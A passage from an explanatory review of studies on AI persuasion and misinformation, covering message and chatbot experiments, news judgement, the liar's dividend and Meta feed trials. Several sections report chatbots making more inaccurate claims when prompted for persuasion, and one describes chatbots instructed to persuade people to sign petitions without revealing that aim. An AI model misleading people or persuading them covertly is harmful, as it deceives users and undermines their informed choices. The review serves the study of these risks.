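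These effects are small and similar to those in other persuasion experiments. They may also overstate the messages' effect on the whole public, because the first two experiments left out people whose support was already above 95 and could hardly rise. In those experiments, the AI messages had more effect on people who already leaned towards the policy. The effect was about 5 points smaller for the strongest Republicans than for the strongest Democrats. That gap is larger than the average effect, so strong Republicans can't have moved much, if at all.

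None of these experiments tested misinformation. For ethical reasons, Bai and colleagues didn't ask the models to make false claims. False messages might be more persuasive, because their author can invent supporting facts, or less persuasive, because readers may notice the falsehoods. The experiments do show that a campaign could use AI to produce messages as good as a motivated amateur's for almost no money.

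| Experiment | Outcome | AI-made item | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and colleagues, 2021 | Agreement with the article's claim | up 19 percentage points | up 23 (human propaganda) |
| Barari and colleagues, by 2021 | Deceived by an invented scandal | 42% (video) | 42% (text) |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022, smoking ban | Support on a 0–100 scale | up 3.6 points | up 3.4 (amateur writers) |
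| Bai and colleagues, 2022, weapons ban | Support on a 0–100 scale | up 1.8 points | up 2.4 (amateur writers) |

Professional writers are harder to match than amateurs. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025) tested messages by GPT-4, released in 2023, against messages by human persuasion experts in an experiment with 4,955 participants. GPT-4's messages were about as persuasive as the experts'.

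*Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) found that larger models write more persuasive messages, but with sharply diminishing returns. Under this logarithmic law, each tenfold increase in a model's size brings the same small gain. For example, if going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) added half a point of support, adding another half point would take 100 billion. Most of the larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, and a model that already does both reliably has little left to gain.

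The finding is about model size in models from 2024. Developers have since improved models in other ways, so the finding is weak evidence about what the best models of late 2026 can do. It also applies only to fixed messages. A chatbot can respond to what a person says, and may have more room to improve.

Tailoring a message to its reader has increased its persuasiveness less than the warnings suggest. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

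Earlier studies of tailored messages had seemed to conflict, perhaps because they measured success differently. Bai and colleagues describe one in which people rated messages written for their personality as more persuasive, and another in which tailored messages did no better than a well-written general one at raising support for a policy. These results are compatible, since a reader may appreciate a message that seems written for them without changing their opinion. That is also a reason for caution about any study that measures only credibility.

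### How well people judge the news

Most news isn't made by AI, and many more experiments have tested how people respond to true and false stories in general. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 303 effects from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. In nearly all the studies, people rated the accuracy of real headlines, some true and some that fact-checkers had found false.

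People rated the true headlines as much more accurate than the false ones, with a standardised effect size of 1.12. This held in every country covered. Of the roughly 42,000 participants with individual data, about 80% rated true news as more accurate than false news.

People also made more mistakes about true news than about false news. For example, someone who accepts 60% of true headlines and 20% of false ones is wrong about 40% of the true headlines but only 20% of the false ones, and so errs towards scepticism. The average lean towards scepticism was small, at 0.32. It was stronger when the headline came with a picture, as it would on social media. People were also much more sceptical of news that favoured the other political side.

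A small lean towards disbelief can matter because true news is much more common than false news. If the same person sees 95 true headlines and 5 false ones, they will wrongly reject 38 true ones and accept one false one. Pfänder and Altay conclude that getting people to accept more true news may improve their beliefs more than getting them to reject more false news. But this calculation, like the sceptics' one about reliable and misleading articles, gives every mistake the same weight.

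The finding that people lean towards scepticism depends on which headlines researchers choose. Fact-checkers look for dubious claims, so the false headlines they check are probably easier to spot than false headlines in general. Three American studies with 10,170 participants instead collected headlines automatically as outlets published them, and both participants and fact-checkers rated them soon afterwards. These participants were worse at telling true from false, and they leaned towards believing too much. This is a serious qualification because the 64 other articles may describe how people treat notorious falsehoods better than how they treat the plausible errors they see day to day.

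Valenzuela and Herasimenka report that AI-made falsehoods often seem more believable than the truth, while Pfänder and Altay find that people rate true news as much more believable than false news. This difference may arise because a language model can write a false report in the style of a dull, competent news agency, without the sensational features that give many false stories away. People who are good at noticing those features would then lose much of their advantage.

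Asking people to rate accuracy also makes them think about it, which they may not do while scrolling. But outside an experiment, they can avoid falsehoods by sticking to sources they trust, and they rarely need to judge a headline on its own.

### Seeing the same claim again

In most of these experiments, people see an item once, whereas large volumes of cheap content would show it to them repeatedly. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino described it in 1977, after students rated how likely plausible statements were to be true on three occasions, two weeks apart. Ratings rose for the statements that appeared every time, whether or not they were true. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to take in, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

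Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior exposure increases perceived accuracy of fake news*, found the same with false political headlines. Seeing a headline once made it seem more accurate later, even when it had carried a warning that fact-checkers disputed it. Repetition did not make absurd claims, such as that the earth is a perfect square, seem more accurate.

Distrust can weaken the effect. People discount a repeated claim if they remember hearing it from someone they know to be a liar, but the claim may still feel familiar after they forget who made it. In *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, Orchinik, Bhui and Rand argue that believing repeated claims is a sensible habit where most of what people hear is true. They report that repetition had less effect on participants who had encountered the claims among mostly implausible ones.

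If this is right, an operator who fills a platform with obvious rubbish makes each further repetition less effective. The threat is greater where a few false claims recur among reliable material. Repetition also needs an audience that keeps coming back, and since a small minority of users see most of the false content, it would mainly work on them. If a platform becomes known for fakes, its users may also discount true claims they see there repeatedly.

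### Doubting what is real

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2023) tested whether politicians can benefit from calling a true story fake. In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read or watched reports of politicians' real scandals, each followed by an invented response from the politician. In some responses, politicians suggested that nobody could know what was true anymore. In others, they urged supporters to rally against opponents they accused of spreading lies.

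Both kinds of response raised support for the politician among supporters of either party, and raised it more than apologising or keeping quiet did. They worked against written reports of a scandal but largely failed against video. In a further experiment, a fact-check eliminated the gain.

The liar's dividend is therefore real, at least in surveys. When a politician called a story fake, participants gave the politician the benefit of the doubt about that story, but they did not trust the media less overall.

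The failure of politicians' denials against video evidence is reassuring only if it lasts. The experiments took place before anyone could generate a lifelike video by typing a sentence, when voters had good reason to think that a video of a politician was real. That reason is weaker now. If people have become more sceptical of false video, as the panel found, some of that doubt may extend to genuine video, and denials by politicians caught on camera may work better than they did. Repeating the video experiment today would be one of the more useful ways to study this question.

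Barari and colleagues asked participants to sort real videos from deepfakes. Participants often mistook real videos for fakes, particularly if the video showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) found that a deepfake of Barack Obama was more likely to leave viewers uncertain than to deceive them.

Warnings about AI can add to general distrust. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, showed some of their 897 Canadian participants videos about generative AI and then had them judge news items. As the argument about general distrust predicts, the videos led people to call more of the news false without making them better at telling true from false. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow found in 2022 that telling voters about deepfakes made them disbelieve real political videos without helping them spot fake ones. Designers of training against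 deepfakes, such as that in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), have to take this result into account.

Labels have a milder version of the same problem. Indicator's *AI generated deceptive content* summarises an experiment by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi in which marking a headline "generated by AI" lowered its perceived accuracy by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for marking it "false". The AI label had this effect whether the headline was true or false, and whether a person or AI wrote it. The effect is small, but it extends to accurate reporting by newsrooms that disclose their use of AI.

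These results complicate the most hopeful finding in the panel's meta-analysis. Explaining to people beforehand how AI makes content, and that it makes errors, lowered the perceived credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. But if a study measures only belief in false items, that drop could mean that people judged better or that they doubted everything more. Pfänder and Altay point out that media-literacy tips, fact-checks and educational games have sometimes reduced belief in true news as well as false news, and they want every such test to include both.

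Some kinds of preparation may avoid this problem. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports that teaching people the tactics behind false claims can improve their judgement without making them more cynical. Learning to recognise a particular trick gives people a reason to doubt some items and not others, unlike a general warning that anything might be fake.

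Correcting the specific falsehood also seems to work better than discrediting AI in general. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, an advance warning reduced people's trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the influence of the misleading article they then read. Debunking the article afterwards reduced its influence, but only the warning and debunking together eliminated it.

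## Experiments with persuasive chatbots

In the main experiments that used conversations instead of fixed messages, chatbots argued for ordinary political positions and candidates, so the results show how far a conversation can change opinions. Researchers had to check the chatbots' claims to find out whether the chatbots also misled people.

The largest of these studies is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, which *Science* published in December 2025. British adults recruited online talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions, which the researchers had balanced between left and right. The study collected 76,977 responses, and the supplement gives the number of people as 42,357. The paper originally described the responses as participants, but a correction in February 2026 clarified that many people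 took part more than once.

### How the researchers measured persuasion

Participants first rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. They then exchanged messages with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position, and rated the same statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for their initial ones. Hackenburg and colleagues call the units percentage points, but they are points on the rating scale, not percentages of people.

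The average effect across everything tested was 9.4 points. On a similar scale, Bai and colleagues had found effects of about 2 to 4 points for written messages, though on other issues and in another country. Participants could stop after two exchanges without losing their basic pay, but their conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes.

A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved people by about 10.5 points, while a 200-word message from the same model moved others by 6.9. Some of the difference may come from the amount of argument rather than the back-and-forth, because nine minutes of conversation contain far more text than the message. An earlier, smaller study by Argyle and colleagues found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

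A month later, participants who had talked to another model, GPT-4o, still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect. Less would probably have remained if they had only been saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

### Why size and personal data mattered less than training and prompts

Developers first train a language model on a large amount of text, which takes more computing power for larger models. Then, in post-training, they teach it to behave in particular ways, such as answering questions helpfully. Whoever runs the chatbot then gives it written instructions, called a prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues compared models that differed in each of these respects, and they also gave some models personal information about the user.

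| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the first stage of training | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several draft replies, open models | 2.3 |
| The same method, commercial models | 0.6 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 |

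The two versions of GPT-4o are apparently the same size, yet the gap in persuasiveness between them is larger than the 3.2 points that the researchers predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power. That prediction extrapolates beyond the data, and only OpenAI knows exactly what it changed between the versions. Still, size can't be the main reason some leading models persuade more than others, because GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 are both thought to be larger than the newer GPT-4o and both persuaded people less.

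The researchers also tried their own post-training, but training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations hardly improved persuasion. They got better results when the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and a second model chose the one most likely to persuade. According to the preprint by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), this raised the effect of a small version of Llama, a model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

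A group with little money could therefore run a persuasive chatbot without depending on a company that might shut it down. But it would need the model that chooses the replies, and the researchers trained theirs on 56,283 conversations with paid participants. Such a group could hardly afford to repeat that work, though it could use a model that someone else released.

Personal information added only 0.4 points, whether the model received it in a prompt or in training. Some models got people's age, gender, party and political leanings as well as their opinion on the issue, and no method of using such data added more than a point. This doesn't rule out a benefit from tailoring, because the chatbots without this information could still respond to what people told them during the conversation.

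Prompts mattered more. The researchers tried eight, including prompts that told the model to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral values, or to listen at length before arguing. Telling the model to provide plenty of facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to moral values and listening at length both did worse than the basic instruction. Human canvassers have had success with listening, so it may work less well when the listener is a machine.

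### More claims, and more false ones

Chatbots that made more factual claims were generally more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the eight prompts and found that each additional claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when prompted to provide information, and fewer than 10 otherwise.

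To test whether the claims were true, the researchers used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from the conversations. A version of the model with web search then rated each one from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted anything above 50 as accurate. On a subset of claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Overall, 81% of the claims counted as accurate.

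The settings that increased persuasion usually reduced accuracy. With the information prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. That model was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older version. Choosing the most persuasive draft reply lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points. The exact levels are less reliable than the direction, since 56% of GPT-4.5's claims under the information prompt were accurate in one experiment and 72% in the next.

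To estimate what a determined campaign could achieve, the researchers identified the 500 conversations whose combination of model, training and prompt should have been the most persuasive. These conversations moved people's views by 15.9 points, or by 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start and so had more room to move. They contained 22.5 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average conversation contained 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. Participants in them therefore read about seven inaccurate claims and 16 accurate ones, compared with about one and five in the average conversation.

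False claims don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that AI is equally persuasive when it tells the truth and when it lies. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, among conversations with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. They also told one large model to make up information, which didn't make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

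A likely explanation is that a model made to produce many facts runs out of those it can state reliably and makes up the rest. If so, campaigns could mislead people unintentionally by choosing the most persuasive chatbot. This is the strongest connection between persuasion and misinformation in these experiments.

But a model can be more persuasive without being less accurate. Among open models with identical post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training on successful conversations made models about 5 percentage points more accurate and no less persuasive. A developer who cared about accuracy could probably avoid much of the loss.

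### What a shift of four points says about votes

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* the same month, studied real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans rated their preference on a scale from 0 for Kamala Harris to 100 for Donald Trump. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported one of the two. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and about a third of the US effect, roughly 1.3 points, remained after a month. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved people who opposed a candidate about 10 points towards that candidate.

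An average shift of 3.9 points doesn't show how many votes changed. If 25 Trump supporters all move from 95 to 91, the average shift is 4 points and all 25 will still vote for Trump. If one of them moves from 98 to 0 and the other 24 don't move, the average shift is about the same, but Trump has lost a vote. A journal referee raised this problem in the review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), noting that a move from 100 to 98 is a very small concession and asking how many people had crossed the midpoint.

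Some of the movement on the scale carried over to people's stated choice of candidate. Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day, and they report the results in the supplement. Americans who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than those who had talked to the pro-Trump one. The corresponding difference for Trump was 2.2 points. In Canada the differences were 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland they were 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki.

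These differences compare people who talked to opposing chatbots, so they combine the effects of both. Among people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, support for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points from before the conversation to after it. The researchers hadn't planned the US analysis of vote choice in advance, and nobody checked how participants actually voted.

Even 2 points would be a large effect for a campaign. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in the same issue of *Nature*, puts the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. But advertisements reach people who have not agreed to a political discussion. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), and they were paid to take part.

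They could evidently be persuaded despite knowing this. But a campaign's chatbot might be less persuasive than a researcher's, because voters would know which side it was on. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of mistaken beliefs about economics when they saw it as politically biased.

The effects may have been larger in Canada and Poland because people there knew less to begin with. By late 2024, almost all Americans must have had an opinion about Trump. Vargiu and Nai report that the effect was also above 10 points in Massachusetts, where chatbots argued about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Goldstein and colleagues' propaganda articles, which also had large effects, were about similarly unfamiliar subjects. Chatbots may therefore be a greater threat in local contests and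 referendums than in the presidential elections that most of the warnings are about.

Facts seem to have mattered here too, though less consistently. When Lin and colleagues told the pro-Poilievre chatbot to avoid facts and evidence, the 9.8-point difference in stated votes fell to about 3. They detected no such drop in the effect on vote choice for Carney or the Polish candidates. In all three countries, chatbots made more inaccurate claims for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told every chatbot to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai suggest the models have more information on one side than on the other. The models may also have repeated false claims from the candidates' own campaigns.

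### Chatbots against people

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 7 studies that directly compared how persuasive AI and people are. The studies had 17,422 participants and gave 12 comparisons. The average difference was a standardised effect size of 0.02 in AI's favour, which is practically nothing and could easily be due to chance.

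But the individual results varied widely. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. AI seems to have been more persuasive than people in some studies and less persuasive in others, so the average is a poor guide to any particular use of it. They tried to explain the variation by model, subject and format, and found that AI did better in conversations than with single messages. But they fitted five explanatory factors to only 12 results, and they acknowledge that almost any pattern can appear to fit so few.

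The meta-analysis was also out of date soon after it appeared, because its search for studies ended in May 2025 and the newest model it covered was Claude 3.7. Seven of the 12 comparisons used single messages, several of them written by GPT-3.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 Americans. They used four of the models to argue that illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower in-state tuition at state colleges. These conversations raised the share of people who supported the policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds.

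That is the study's only direct comparison with an advertisement. A second video, against a higher minimum wage, appeared as a blank page because of a technical fault, so the researchers used a figure from an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the samples. By that estimate, the chatbots shifted opinion by 13.6 percentage points and the video by 5.9. The three newest models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, were not tested against any human competitor. Claude models were the most persuasive overall and Grok the least.

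The benchmark also casts doubt on the rule that chatbots persuade more when they give more information. Chen and colleagues used the same information prompt as Hackenburg and colleagues, and on average it made no difference. It seemed to make Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. The benchmark covers only two issues, compared with 707 in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, but it uses newer models.

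### Against champions and professionals

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest test so far. In three experiments on political attitudes, people in Britain had a typed conversation with either an AI model or a human persuader. They rated one of ten policy positions from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group chatted with AI about a non-political topic.

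The researchers worked hard to find good opponents. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Finally, the researchers hired 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

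| Persuader | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During about eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their scores rose slightly, but the improvement could be due to chance. No individual debater or lay persuader beat the AI's average by more than chance would explain. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% came to support it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

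The AI's lead depended on how much it wrote and how fast. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the coached debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of about that length and speed, its lead over them disappeared.

The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation and the restricted AI about 12. Across human and AI persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues infer that the volume of claims explains much of AI's advantage. But it can't explain all of it. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, so they must have been making only four or five by the end. They were still as persuasive as the restricted AI, so each of their claims apparently had more effect.

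The people being persuaded had a sense of whether the persuader had lied or made things up, but it was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. False claims also made them feel they had learned something just as much as true ones did. Some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

### What changed after the meta-analysis

AI was about as persuasive as people in the pooled studies, but it later beat experts. The comparison with experts used newer models, took place in conversation, and gave the human persuaders much more to gain by winning. The larger payments can't explain why AI won, because they went to the humans and, if they had any effect, should have narrowed the gap.

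Conversation explains much of the difference, provided that there is no limit on how much the AI can write. In most of the older studies, each side produced one short text, so AI couldn't use its speed. The restricted AI had as many exchanges as the unrestricted one but only tied with the coached debaters, so taking turns was not enough to put it ahead of the best people.

Newer models probably account for some of the change as well. Chen, Kalla and colleagues found in 2025 that an older Claude model did no better than a campaign video, whereas the newer models won in much the same setting. The restricted AI, held to human length and speed, was also as persuasive as coached champions, while GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had only equalled amateurs in Bai and colleagues' experiments. But nobody has tested an old model and a new one against the same experts, so we can't say how much of the change is due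 to the models.

All the human persuaders had to type, which is an unusual handicap for debaters and canvassers. They wrote 54 words in 95 seconds, or about 34 words a minute, much slower than people normally speak. In a spoken conversation, people could make more claims, and the AI couldn't deliver 294 words in an instant. The result applies to texting and online discussion, which campaigns use, but it doesn't show that AI would be more persuasive than a canvasser on the doorstep.

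Most of the effect was also temporary. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. AI was still ahead, but by only 1.5 points. A campaign that relied on chatbots would do best to use them shortly before the vote, or repeatedly.

### From opinions to actions

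Except for a few in Lin and colleagues' work, all the results so far concern ratings of policies or candidates. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that measured what people did. They involved 14,779 British adults, who gave 17,950 responses.

The researchers used real petitions by British organisations, on subjects such as nuclear war, facial recognition, the treatment of pigs and asylum seekers' right to work. Participants talked to an AI model for about seven minutes. In most cases the model had instructions to persuade them to sign a petition without revealing this aim, while a control group talked to AI about a neutral subject such as recycling. Afterwards, everyone could sign. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on the petition's page, agreed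 to receive updates from the organisation, and submitted the form.

The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The second experiment used several newer models, some different petitions, and prompts designed to produce action, so the larger effect doesn't show that AI became more persuasive in those six months.

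Effects on money were smaller. In the first experiment, the AI conversations led participants to give the organisation an extra 4.9% of a bonus they had received, worth about 8 pence on average. Participants could also raise money for the organisation by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. The conversations added only 2.3 clicks, and this effect was no longer clear when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty. The conversations also made participants 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave the money they had raised with the organisation instead of moving it to another charity.

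More surprisingly, the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most weren't the ones that got the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18.

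These correlations compare versions of the chatbot, so they don't show that a person's opinion is unrelated to whether that person signs. They also rest on so few cases that a moderate correlation could easily exist undetected. A correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 with eight strategies, or about 0.5 with 15 combinations, before researchers could rule out chance. In the second experiment, the strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

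The evidence about information is firmer because the researchers assigned the prompts at random. In the first experiment, prompting the chatbot to give facts about the issue had nearly three times as large an effect on support for the petition as other prompts did, but it didn't produce more signatures. In the second, the same approach was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures. The most effective strategy for getting signatures let the model combine all the others, including asking for a series of small commitments and helping people plan when and how to act.

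The difference probably arises because the two effects occurred mostly in different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who already had. Someone who has always wanted to protect trees may sign after a seven-minute reminder without changing their mind about anything. In such cases AI affects behaviour without first changing a belief, a possibility missing from the usual account in which exposure changes beliefs and beliefs then change actions.

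For the same reason, a rise in signatures isn't evidence that anyone came to believe something false. The control group also heard nothing about the cause before the chance to sign, so part of the effect may come from having any conversation about it. The experiments didn't compare the AI with a human persuader or a leaflet. And signing takes a paid participant very little effort when the petition is already on the screen.

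### Which earlier conclusions this weakens

The petition experiments most clearly weaken the advice that chatbots persuade best by packing in facts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had strong evidence for that advice, but only for opinions, and it seems to fail for at least one kind of action. Their ranking of post-training, prompts, model size and personal information was also based only on changes of opinion. Personal information, for example, added little to those changes, but it might help a campaign find supporters who need only a reminder to act, which nobody has tested in these experiments.

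The comparisons between AI and people are also less informative about behaviour than they seemed, because nearly all the studies in the meta-analysis measured opinions or intentions. The comparison with experts does include evidence on charitable giving. In a fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years competed with Claude Opus 4.6. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. On average, those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. When the researchers offered people another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect.

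It is unclear what these results imply for voting, which takes more effort than signing a petition and usually happens days or weeks after a conversation. Lin and colleagues found that the pro-Harris chatbot raised Harris supporters' stated likelihood of voting by about 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the pro-Trump chatbot had a similar effect on Trump supporters. This resembles the petition results, in which people mostly acted on views they already held. But in Canada the chatbots produced no clear overall increase in supporters' stated likelihood of voting, and in Poland only the pro-Trzaskowski chatbot did.

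## Trials and estimates outside the survey setting

The largest field experiments on social media took place around the 2020 US election, when Meta worked with academics to alter the Facebook and Instagram feeds of users who had agreed to take part. Participants kept using their usual apps, so the results reflect ordinary use, including all the posts that people scroll past. These trials predate the AI tools that now make false content easy to produce, but they test whether people believe more false things when they see more false content, which the argument about mass production assumes.

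### Removing untrustworthy sources from the feed

In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) first measured how much content from untrustworthy sources reached all active US adults on the two platforms. They counted a page, group, website or account as untrustworthy if Meta had given it at least two strikes based on outside fact-checkers' ratings, according to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026).

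Untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, and 0.1% on Instagram. About 23% of Facebook users, or 53 million accounts, received 80% of the exposure. Most of it came from sources that users had chosen to follow, as sceptics would expect. Among the most exposed 2.5% of Facebook users, untrustworthy sources made up at least 14% of everything they saw. In *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of UTS puts the share for the same 2.5% at roughly 60% when only political and social content from pages and groups is counted.

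The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020 with nearly 16,000 users. For half of them, Meta removed posts by untrustworthy sources from the feed, which cut exposure there by about 70%. Total views of these posts fell by less, about 54% on each platform, from 5.6 to 2.6 a day on Facebook and from 22.9 to 10.6 on Instagram. Users could presumably still reach the posts in other ways, such as by opening a page directly. Over the three months, the average user in this group saw about 270 fewer of these posts on Facebook, or about 1,100 fewer on Instagram.

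Before seeing the data, the researchers chose ten outcomes for each platform, including belief in false claims, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, polarisation and trust in the media. They detected no effect on any of the outcomes, even among people who had already seen a lot of this content.

The timing makes this more informative, because the claim that the election had been stolen spread most widely in November and December 2020, so many people were making up their minds about it during the experiment. Magdalena Wojcieszak, one of the researchers, offers an explanation in the University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media*. She argues that most people take little interest in politics, and that those who do see such content already hold strong views, which may be why they look for it.

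### How small an effect could have escaped notice

A trial that detects nothing is reassuring only about effects large enough for it to detect. A standard rule of thumb gives a rough idea of that size. For two groups of n people each, and an outcome measured in standard deviations:

smallest effect a trial will usually detect ≈ 2.8 × √(2/n)

With 8,000 people in each group, the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect is about 0.04 standard deviations. If the 16,000 participants were split evenly between Facebook and Instagram, each comparison had about 4,000 people per group, and the smallest detectable effect is about 0.06. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would lower these figures, while dropouts and the stricter standard that researchers apply when they test ten outcomes at once would raise them.

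For a false belief that 30% of people hold, 0.04 to 0.06 standard deviations is about 2 to 3 percentage points, and a smaller change could easily have escaped notice. In an analysis of only the most exposed tenth of participants, the belief would have had to change by about 6 to 9 points to be detected. The finding that even these heavy consumers didn't change is therefore much weaker evidence than the finding about the average user.

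### Removing political advertisements

*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, reports a companion trial of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For six weeks before the election, Meta replaced all political advertisements in some participants' feeds with non-political ones. The average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political advertisements a week.

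Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout, views of the candidates or belief that the election was fair. The trial was large enough to rule out effects above 0.043 standard deviations on most attitudes. Americans' dislike of the other party has grown by about 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so the advertisements can't have added more than about two years' worth of that growth.

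Yet an effect too small to detect could still have been worth paying for. Allcott and colleagues calculate that $1,000 of presidential advertising on Facebook produced at most 30 net votes, and possibly none, where a voter who switches sides counts as two. An earlier estimate for television is about six votes per $1,000, so the trial can't rule out that Facebook advertisements produced five times as many votes per dollar.

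Campaigns showed these advertisements mostly to their own supporters, and few were meant to change anyone's mind. Of the presidential ones, 46% asked for donations and 26% aimed to persuade. The trial is therefore evidence of what ordinary campaign advertising did in 2020, and much weaker evidence of what a determined effort at persuasion could do.

Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, studied an advertising campaign by Acronym, a left-leaning organisation. Acronym spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media advertisements against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five closely contested states. It targeted people who followed politics little and had no strong preference. The researchers compared 1,711,547 voters in the target group with 287,735 whom Acronym had left out at random. Those in the target group saw an average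 of 754 advertisements, which answers a common complaint that field experiments test too little exposure to matter.

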